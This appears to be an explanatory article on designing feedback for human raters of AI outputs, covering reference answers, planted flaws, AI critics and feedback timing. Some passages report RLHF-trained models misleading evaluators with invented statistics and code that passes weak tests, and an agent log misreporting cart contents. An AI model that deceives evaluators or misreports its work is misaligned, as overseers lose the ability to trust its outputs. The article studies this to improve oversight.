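# Feedback Design for Human Raters of AI Behaviour

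## What raters of AI behaviour do, and when practice improves them

A rater of AI behaviour is a person who judges what an AI system has written or done. Raters may be crowd workers, contractors, specialists such as doctors and programmers, or employees of the company that built the system. Each judgement, or rating, is a score, a choice between two answers, a flag or a written finding. AI developers use ratings to train models, compare them and help decide which ones to release. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

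Feedback here means information that raters receive about their own work, for example that an answer they flagged was sound or that one they approved contained an invented citation. AI researchers also call the ratings themselves "human feedback", as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Feedback design covers what raters learn about their own judgements, how soon, from whom, and what happens after they make a mistake.

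### Five rating jobs

The most familiar job is choosing the better of two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million such votes. Paid raters often also record how much better one answer is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a plain A or B before training. The winning answer may still be poor, because the rater has only judged it better than the other one.

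A second job is scoring a single answer, on a plain scale or against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI pays people to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user was trying to do, critique several versions of the reply and score each from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. With a rubric, raters score each criterion separately. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), three raters scored 360 comments on students' work, some from teaching assistants and some from a language model, on criteria such as guidance and conversational tone.

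What raters appear to think of an answer depends on which of these two jobs a developer gives them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Four raters from a pool of 13 scored each answer from 1 to 7, and four from a separate pool of 13 compared each pair side by side. The order implied by the scores clashed with the direct choice in 58% of comparisons. Raters gave higher scores to denser answers, but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers together. The clashes fell mostly on pairs that raters saw as close in quality, so the figure is less alarming than it looks.

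Other raters flag breaches of a policy. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser) refuse and comply when they should. A person reviews only the hard cases, where two AI judges disagree, their confidence is low, or the record supports more than one reading. Before deciding, the person sees the policy rule, the disputed turns, the state of the environment before and after, and both AI judges' verdicts.

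Reviewing a long agent transcript takes longer. For *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), raters checked every step of agent runs from industrial workflows for fabricated information, without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Each run took 8 to 12 minutes. People can miss errors in such records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent. One of them believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. On a harder task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer.

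The fifth job is red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and record its failures. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a former rater recalls tasks that consisted of trying to get a model to break its own rules on offensive content. Red teamers have an advantage over the other raters because they see at once whether the model misbehaved, although they may never hear whether the failure was new or serious.

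### Where the ratings go

Many ratings end up in a reward model, a model that developers train to predict ratings and then use to train the AI system itself. For comparisons, the standard recipe, which Bansal and colleagues also used, takes a prompt x, the answer a that the rater chose and the answer b that the rater rejected, and adjusts the reward model's scoring function g to make this quantity small:

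−log σ( g(x, a) − g(x, b) )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The formula treats careful and careless choices the same way, so if raters share a mistaken habit, such as favouring long answers, the reward model learns that habit as though it were a sign of quality. Random mistakes do less harm because they partly cancel out over many ratings.

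Ratings also become benchmark scores. Arena's votes feed a public leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues note that buyers use such leaderboards to choose models, while providers watch user ratings for signs that a release has got worse. Google said in a statement that appears in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* that ratings do not directly alter its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A release decision, however, can depend on a single rating. A few bad ratings may have little effect on an average over thousands, but if only one transcript out of five hundred contains an attempt to hide a deleted database, catching it depends on the person who reads that transcript.

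### What makes a rating usable as evidence

Ratings are usable evidence about a model when they are accurate, consistent and calibrated, and when they catch rare serious failures. A set of ratings can have some of these properties without the others.

Ratings are accurate when they match a reference answer, which may come from a known fact, a planted flaw, an expert panel or a later outcome. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a survey of how researchers build text datasets, divides consistency into stability, meaning that ratings of similar items do not drift over time, and reproducibility, meaning that different raters reach the same result from the same instructions. Teams usually report reproducibility as an agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Klie and colleagues stress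 that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels. For example, two raters who misread the guidelines in the same way can agree and both be wrong.

Drift is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis to models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% across all the votes they analysed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. A developer who compared "both are bad" rates from one season to the next would have seen an apparent decline in models that had not changed.

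Agreement can also make raters look more reliable than they are when what they are looking for has low prevalence, meaning that few of the reviewed items contain it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one researcher checked automatic labels on agent transcripts. On whether the agent had really verified its answer, 75 of 81 human labels were "no". Two judges who nearly always say "no" will mostly agree even if they read nothing. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review conditions also favoured agreement, because the researcher could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 transcripts, confirmed them all in a single step.

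For rare problems, then, two separate rates are more informative. The hit rate is the share of real problems that a rater flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater wrongly flags. Calibration is the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right. Suppose a rater checks 100 outputs, ten of which contain a serious error, and says how sure he is each time (the figures are invented):

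| Rater's verdict | Serious error present | Output sound | Total | Share of verdicts that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 | 40% | 80% |
| Passed | 4 | 81 | 85 | 95% | 95% |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 | 87% | 93% |

The hit rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The rater was very well calibrated on the outputs he passed, where he was 95% sure and right 95% of the time. He was overconfident on those he flagged, where he was 80% sure but right only 40% of the time. Overall he was right 87 times in 100. A person who passed every output unread would have been right 90 times, but would have missed all 10 outputs that should have been flagged.

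Neither rate means much alone, because a rater can always raise the hit rate by flagging more. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, acting as a rater, flagged all 132 of the AI-made portraits but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a judge tells the two kinds of item apart, from bias, which answer the judge leans toward. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the rater in the table, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. If his supervisor tells him only that he missed four errors, he may flag more of everything, which would raise his hit rate but leave his d′ unchanged.

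Raters' own confidence is a weak substitute for such figures. Among the 1,667 adults in the portrait study, self-rated confidence correlated moderately with accuracy, at 0.38. Because this correlation is across people, it helps to identify the better judges but is little help in deciding which of one person's verdicts to trust. Spotting fake portraits is also a much narrower task than judging an AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a task closer to that job, in which twelve people tried a redesigned display of an agent's work. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they felt surer than before that the agent was correct.

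### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Whether raters get better simply by rating depends on conditions that *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* set out in 2009. Kahneman and Klein, who wrote it, were psychologists from rival schools and started from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders, who under pressure usually thought of one plan and needed no other. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he knew how each would turn out, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

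They agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings to mind a stored pattern that supplies the answer. From this they derived two conditions for acquiring it. The first is an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met this condition when they detected dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers do not meet it, since any public sign of a rising price would already be reflected in the price. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through "prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal".

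When either condition is missing, people still become more confident with experience. Kahneman and Klein borrowed the term "wicked" for environments where feedback is misleading. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true. Kahneman and Klein also argued that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals have real skill in some parts of their job and little in others, often without knowing which. Auditors, for instance, do well with accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud.

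That last point matters for AI rating because one queue of prompts can range from tax law to chemotherapy. The contractors in Engadget's report were newly instructed not to skip prompts outside their expertise, and one of them asked whether skipping wasn't meant to pass the prompt to "someone better".

### Why rating alone teaches little

Ordinary AI rating fails the second condition because raters submit their ratings and hear nothing back. Arena voters learn which two models wrote the answers, but not whether the answer they preferred was correct. Of the 314 papers in Klie and colleagues' survey that involved human raters, 24, or 8%, reported giving those raters feedback. The survey covers text datasets in general, and some teams may have given feedback without reporting it, so the true share may be higher. Workers in the industry also describe being told little. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*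 quotes a contractor on Google's AI products as saying, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used". In a survey of 160 American data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union helped run that survey, and dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented in it.

Serious failures are rare, which makes the shortage worse. If one transcript in a hundred contains one and each transcript takes 8 to 12 minutes, a rater will read for 13 to 20 hours to come across a single real example. Without feedback, the rater may not notice it.

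Raters can get regular feedback on their work. For *SAM 2* (2024), a model that outlines objects in images and video, raters had two days of instruction and one to two weeks on a training queue, and began real work only after someone had checked their output. The vendor and the research team then checked their work by hand and sent feedback every day. Daily feedback suits this task because mistakes, such as an outline that misses a dog's tail, are easy to see, whereas a subtle error in a legal argument takes much longer to establish.

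Chen and colleagues' data are rare evidence of how long practice without feedback affects raters. Voters whom they could follow for at least a month became harsher on unchanged models, by 1.90 points a month on the "both are bad" measure. (The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be households or offices.) People may have learned to notice flaws that were there all along, or their expectations may have risen with each new model. The votes don't show which happened, so it is unclear whether practice improved the voters' judgement. The stronger model's share stayed flat, which suggests that voters as a group did not become better at telling good models from weaker ones.

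The first condition, valid cues, holds for parts of the job, such as checking dates, because a false date is false whichever model produced it. But many of the cues raters use are surface features, and how well these indicate quality changes as models change. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Polish may have been a fair sign of quality in an early model that rarely wrote well-organised answers. Lambert points out that different models have different patterns in their output, which is why developers want comparisons of answers from the current model. For the same reason, what a rater has learned about one model's errors can mislead them when they rate its successor.

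Human ratings may create a feedback loop. Raters reward a feature, the developer trains the next model on their ratings, and that model displays the feature whether or not the answer deserves it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after a model was trained on human ratings, raters' error rate in judging its answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Raters often marked wrong answers as correct with high confidence. These results are now in doubt because ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* found major bugs in the training set-up, and a corrected rerun of one experiment did not support the original result. The critics do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, so the loop remains a reasonable worry, though there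 is little measured evidence for it.

### When "wrong" has no meaning

Some rating jobs ask for a personal preference. A person who likes the shorter of two correct answers has made no error. Telling them that most others chose the longer one would only teach them to guess the majority's taste, and the developer would lose the information it wanted. Klie and colleagues similarly note that low agreement need not mean poor work when a task is inherently subjective.

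Many rating jobs mix matters of taste with questions that a rater can get wrong. Project Lily raters judge tone, which is partly a matter of taste, but they can also misapply OpenAI's written guidelines against flattery, excess emojis and claims to human experience. Stable guidelines help, but one of these raters complained that theirs keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which also reports that the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. Even checking an agent's finished task can be partly subjective. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study noticed an error and decided that the result was good enough anyway. Anyone who plans to send feedback therefore has to decide which questions have ratings that can be wrong, and give feedback only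 on those.

### Timely, specific, consequential

When a rating can be wrong, Kahneman and Klein's account suggests that feedback on it should be timely, frequent and unambiguous. Timely feedback arrives while the rater still remembers what prompted the judgement. The professionals Kahneman had in mind, such as finance specialists and intelligence analysts, got "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgements and stayed overconfident.

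Feedback should address a particular rating and identify what the rater missed or misread in the output. When Kahneman assessed candidates in the army, he received accurate, damning feedback from the officer school, but it came as a statistic about the whole set of assessments, and he still felt that he understood each candidate. A rater's monthly accuracy score has the same weakness.

Feedback should also have consequences, so that something the rater cares about depends on being right. Kahneman and Klein observed that people in fields with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seem to know the limits of their competence. By contrast, a contractor in IBTimes Australia's account of the firings admitted to choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst, and doubted that it made much difference.

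The three qualities can conflict. In the same account, contractors who use AI to help rate ChatGPT answers lose their place on the project, so the feedback has consequences, but their auditors are told not to explain why they suspect someone: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The rule makes sense against cheats, but an honest rater who is suspected for using a lot of dashes is penalised and can't learn from it.

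## Establishing whether a rating was right

To give raters feedback, a team needs a reference answer to compare each rating against. The usual sources are checkable facts and tests, planted flaws, expert panels and written rules. Later outcomes can also be used, but they arrive slowly. All of these sources produce mistakes, and a mistake in a reference answer does more harm than a mistake in a rating because the team repeats it to everyone who rates that item.

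### Facts and tests

The references that take the least effort are facts that someone can look up and tests that a computer can run. They suit dates, quotations, calculations and short programs. Nearly all the work goes into writing the answer key or the tests, and most of the errors are made there too.

Even experts write faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare AI models. Experts rechecked it for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some repairs were to a question's wording, so these counts overstate how many answers were wrong. Still, on questions with a faulty statement or answer, the eight AI models tested scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs.

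Some checks for bad keys take little effort. One is to have whoever writes a reference also write out the reasoning behind it. Contributors to the workshop that produced *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to do this, and in several cases they found that their own answer was wrong. Widespread failure on an item is another warning sign. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in AI models, went back to the exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions on the list were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question, so a person should review each flagged item before any key is changed. The same check works with raters. If most of a team's best raters "fail" an item, someone should reread the item before anyone sends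 them feedback.

### Planted flaws

Many outputs have no key and no test. A team can still give them a reference by putting an error into an output on purpose and recording what the error is. (Teams also plant flaws to show raters more examples of rare failures.)

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had contractors edit subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three tries. Planting bugs spares the team from searching for them, which is slow. Contractors who reviewed code without knowing where the bug was took a median of about 50 minutes per example and still missed many bugs.

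Planted flaws suit outputs where an error is hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, such as code, research plans and agent transcripts. One problem is that they can be too easy. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was so basic that the AI models found the errors easily. Harder errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. Raters may find it just as hard to notice what is missing from a fluent answer, though Litvak did not test people.

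Planted errors can also show signs of having been inserted. In a small audit for *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. They judged that 34% did not fit the sentences around them and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Raters who get feedback on items like these may learn to spot clumsy edits.

The most awkward problem is that a planted flaw may not be a real flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to put one methodological flaw into each of 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers. The median edit changed 2% of the text. People with graduate training in the field then reviewed a sample. They first chose the sounder of two designs without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real. Based on their verdicts, the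 paper estimates that 86% of the items are valid. The figure was 66% among items that the three strongest AI models had all got wrong. In most of the rejected cases, reviewers saw the change as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off or a problem only under certain assumptions.

Gold items are tasks with a reference answer that a team mixes into raters' ordinary work. Teams want some of them to be difficult, but choosing items that good judges miss also brings in items where the judges were right and the reference answer was wrong. Ebadian and colleagues' two-step review is a sensible way to filter these out, preferably with more than the one reviewer per item they could afford.

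A planted flaw also tests only whether a rater finds that flaw. Litvak's AI reviewers made between 125 and 704 comments each, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, even though the papers had real faults too. A rater who flags something other than the planted flaw may likewise be right. Planted cases therefore give a hit rate, but measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate set of outputs that experts have searched and found sound. The hit rate also does not carry over directly to ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had already caught in real ChatGPT answers.

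### Expert panels

Tests can't answer some questions about an output, such as whether a treatment suggestion is sound or a long argument holds together. For these, two experts usually judge the output separately, and a third resolves any disagreement.

Establishing whether a rating was right takes more than two expert readings per item on average. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators judged 2,598 AI responses step by step and agreed at least 95% of the time on each kind of yes-or-no question. But a single disputed step sent the whole response to a further annotator. This happened to 31.7% of responses, which makes about 2.3 readings per response. Long agent transcripts will need more. If two experts agree on 97% of steps and their disagreements fall at random, a 20-step transcript has a 46% chance of containing at least one dispute.

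Taking a majority vote among raters reduces the need for expert review. For part of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item, and a senior researcher stepped in only when all three differed, which happened in 4.2% of 3,600 cases. However, most of the raters can agree on the wrong label.

Recording why experts disagreed also helps. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI systems on the records of patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist settled the annotators' disagreements and sorted them by kind. Some would have changed how a doctor managed the patient, some would not, and in others both annotators were correct but had reported different levels of detail. In that last group, it would have been a mistake to tell either annotator they were wrong.

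Panels typically make two errors. On hard items the reference is often just the adjudicator's opinion, and experts who start from a machine's answer drift towards it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) measured this drift in people marking the grammar of sentences, a task far from AI rating. Where references made by reviewing a computer's analysis differed from those made without one, independent judges preferred the latter in 57% to 64% of cases. Experts who write references should therefore make their own judgement before seeing any AI verdict.

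### Written rules

When a policy governs what a model may do, that policy is the reference for judging whether a rating was right. Written rules suit questions such as whether an agent gave a refund that the terms forbid. Once the rules are well written, checking each item against them takes little effort, and the typical error is that the person or system applying a rule misapplies it.

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written rules to cases. They chose the benchmarks by hand, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often. One benchmark includes a tax form on which the taxpayer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the reference answers skipped that instruction, so in one case it gave a refund of $387 where the taxpayer owed $703.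 Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In another benchmark, an agent must leave no more than one hour between scheduled requests, but the checker allows 24 hours.

The worst damage came from a scoring script that deleted decimal points from the answers to 96 tax questions, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai corrected the script, each of three AI models scored more than 80 percentage points higher on the same answers. A team that scores raters with a script should test the script on some answers known to be right.

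Raters can also be marked wrong for things they could not know, because of flaws in some reference answers. One set of legal questions showed only an extract of the law, and in at least one question the extract left out the tax rates needed for the answer. In another benchmark, the test data contained 60 groups of identical items with contradictory labels, so two raters could give the same verdict on the same material and get opposite feedback. These groups covered only 143 of 11,545 items, but searching for duplicates takes almost no effort.

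### When the reference is doubtful

An unreliable answer key does the most harm to the best raters. In an invented example, raters judge 1,000 yes-or-no items against a key that is right 90% of the time, and the key's errors are unrelated to theirs. A mediocre rater who is right 70% of the time is marked wrong 340 times, and the key is mistaken in 70 of those cases. An excellent rater who is right 95% of the time is marked wrong 140 times, and the key is mistaken in 95 of those cases. An excellent rater who takes these corrections seriously will learn to predict the key, which will raise the rater's score but make the ratings worse.

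When the answer key records the majority's choice, raters learn to conform, and it can be hard to tell conformity from accuracy even in careful studies. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that splits two AI answers into separate claims and links the matching ones. In a test with 160 online participants, the display improved accuracy by about 5% and added 18 seconds per comparison. But accuracy was measured as agreement with the popular vote in an existing set of preferences, so the display may have helped people notice more or made their choices more typical.

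On subjective tasks, a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, is 0.27 in a well-known dataset of emotions in text and 0.46 in one of hate speech. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences of opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) points out that the two can't be separated from the ratings alone when nobody has specified a right answer. Vague guidelines also cause disagreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes criteria with unclear boundaries, which tighter guidance can often fix, from categories that overlap by design, which need rethinking.

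One workable rule for sorting items is to have two qualified people rate each one separately, using only the material that raters see, and write down their grounds:

1. If they agree and point to the same fact, test result or rule, the item has an answer. An example is a legal memo that cites a court case that does not exist.
2. If they disagree, let them talk. If one of them changes sides for a reason that a third expert, who did not hear the discussion, also accepts, experts can settle the item by discussion. An example is whether a paragraph in a government document counts as confidential advice.
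3. If they still disagree, although each can state the other's reasons fairly, the item is legitimately contested. An example is whether a joke about a religious custom is offensive.

A third expert is included because discussions sometimes end when the junior person gives in. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which used deliberation to reduce disagreement, warns that the success of deliberation depends on the participants and the task.

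Raters can agree on an item without establishing the right answer. For *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys labelled the same 447 paragraphs according to whether they belonged to an agency's internal deliberations. They disagreed on 75, many of which came from talking points for officials' public appearances. After a discussion, they agreed on every paragraph. But legal precedent had not settled how to treat talking points, so their agreement was a convention for that project and did not establish what the law was. Feedback on such an item should tell raters how the project treats talking points, but raters who chose differently before the convention existed did not make a mistake.

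Contested items stay out of feedback, as do the matters of taste in the previous section. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement on highly subjective tasks as information worth keeping, partly because it tends to vary with where raters live and who they are. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* estimates that measuring this disagreement properly takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. A team that cannot afford this can at least store every rating and leave the item out of raters' scores.

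Some items can't be classified because nobody available knows enough. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 undecided questions with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Such items may well have an answer, but they don't belong in feedback either until someone finds it.

### Outputs that raters cannot easily check

The sorting rule assumes that qualified people can find the answer given enough time, but ordinary raters seldom have enough. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested how well people judge answers under time limits, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Thirty-five freelance evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right one of two answers about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces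 of words), too long to read in that time, and the model supplied an argument for its choice. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. People without time limits had supplied the references by choosing the correct answers for the passages and writing an average of 34 tests for each program.

The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after it was trained on a stand-in for human approval. The stand-in was a reward model for the questions. For the programs, it was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests themselves. After training, people approved more outputs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. These are false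 positives in the study's terms, because the evaluators wrongly said "correct". For a rater looking for errors they are misses, so the hit rate, the share of wrong answers caught, fell from 59% to 35% on the questions and from 70% to 52% on the programs.

On the questions, the trained model misled evaluators with invented statistics and quotations that looked authoritative. On the programs, students missed faulty code because it passed all of the three to five tests they each wrote. The students had not put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

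The bugs found in the later re-examination undermine the claim that ordinary training causes this. During training on the questions, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have found the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the critics gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a model that could read all of it, and let the model reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They corrected only this one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people, though they found that cutting also affected about 30% of the programming problems. The original researchers replied that such cutting is common in practice, and that hiding the story imitated human judges who lack the time to read it.

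Some of the findings still apply to feedback design. The bugs affected the second stage of training, and before that stage people already accepted 41% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The trained models' outputs also fooled real people, even though they were produced in an unusual way. It is not yet known how often normal training produces outputs like them.

If hurried raters could not check a piece of work, their agreement does not show that their ratings were right. The reference rating has to come from people with more time, more information or better tools. Feedback should distinguish errors the rater could have caught in three minutes from errors they could not. Telling a rater to be more careful does not help with the second kind, which calls for more time, the missing document or a better checking tool.

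### Planted errors and AI critiques

Planted errors can be used to measure how much raters miss, and AI critiques can help them miss less. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and asked others to criticise the summaries. Without help, the critics found the intended flaw 27% of the time. When they could also see eight criticisms from an AI model, they found it 45% of the time and took about as long. The summaries' writers considered a similar share of the critics' criticisms valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it).

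McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to ratings that people had already given. They ran their critic model, CriticGPT, on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating dropped that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged, and its criticism may have swayed the reviewers. Even so, a single contractor's "flawless" rating clearly can't serve as the reference for judging other ratings.

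Later work is less encouraging about how much help raters can use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for raters judging whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. It focused on 280 sentences where the AI checker was unsure and unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters only the checker's search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help brought a significant gain. Adding the checker's verdict and reasoning helped when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than with no help.

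In a later round with a more practised pool, the quotations also stopped helping, and the checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters worse. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. This rise is one of the few signs that raters improve with practice, although it could also have come from weaker raters leaving. Either way, a team should recheck from time to time whether its checking aid still helps.

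A wider test had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong, so people were mostly adopting good suggestions and seldom catching bad ones. Breaking a question into smaller parts helped with reading long texts and searching for facts, but it didn't help with three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about and missed whether someone in it was deceiving. Raters who look for deception in transcripts therefore can't count on this kind of help. The model was GPT-5-mini, which newer systems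 have since overtaken, so the figures are a poor guide to how good today's suggestions would be.

### How a critic's errors enter the reference

Critic models also make mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found that their models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, and that the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. Contractors who worked from the critic's draft made fewer false reports than the critic alone but more than people working without it. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so the problems they considered were largely those the critic had raised.

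Suppose a critic reports a security hole that doesn't exist, and an expert who is short of time finds the description plausible and records the program as faulty. The program then becomes a gold item, and every rater who correctly approves it is told that they missed a security hole. Some of them start to flag harmless code of the same kind, and the reward model learns from those flags. The researcher in the previous section who confirmed automatic labels in bulk risked this kind of error.

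Errors that the critic misses are harder to notice. If experts look only at outputs the critic has flagged, every flaw it overlooks stays in the reference as sound work, and raters who spot such a flaw are told they raised a false alarm. Litvak's results suggest that omissions would be overrepresented among these missed flaws. Using several critics reduces the problem. His best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all of his systems together caught 93.

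AI judges can also share the raters' weaknesses. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models that Ebadian and colleagues tested, identified the sounder of two designs 77.9% of the time, regardless of which came first. The models often preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. Feedback from such a judge would teach raters to favour designs with these qualities even when they are flawed.

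A team can measure these errors before it relies on a critic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. People checked all 316 of the tool's flags in 60 papers to learn how often they were right. The researchers also put 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the tool found, to learn how much it missed. A team that builds references needs both figures for each type of task. It should also have experts review a random sample of the outputs that the critic passed, and write down their own verdicts before they see the critic's.

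## When to tell raters how they did

A team with a reference answer can show it to the rater at once, at the end of a batch or days later. In experiments, people get better at a judgement task when they hear the outcome straight after each judgement, and mostly don't when they hear nothing. These experiments don't test delayed feedback, so the case against delay rests partly on a model of how people learn. Immediate feedback has drawbacks, and for many questions about AI behaviour nobody knows the answer that soon.

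### Feedback after every judgement

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether people can learn to tell AI writing from human writing. They had GPT-4o continue 672 passages from a varied collection of Czech texts, and cut its continuations and the original ones to about 100 words each. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, each judged 17 pairs of continuations, picking the text a person had written and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned after every pair whether they were right, and saw both texts again with labels. The other group got their results only at the end.

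Participants who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't and the 50% expected from guessing. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, but without it people did no better on late pairs than on early ones. People who often used AI were no better at the task than people who rarely did.

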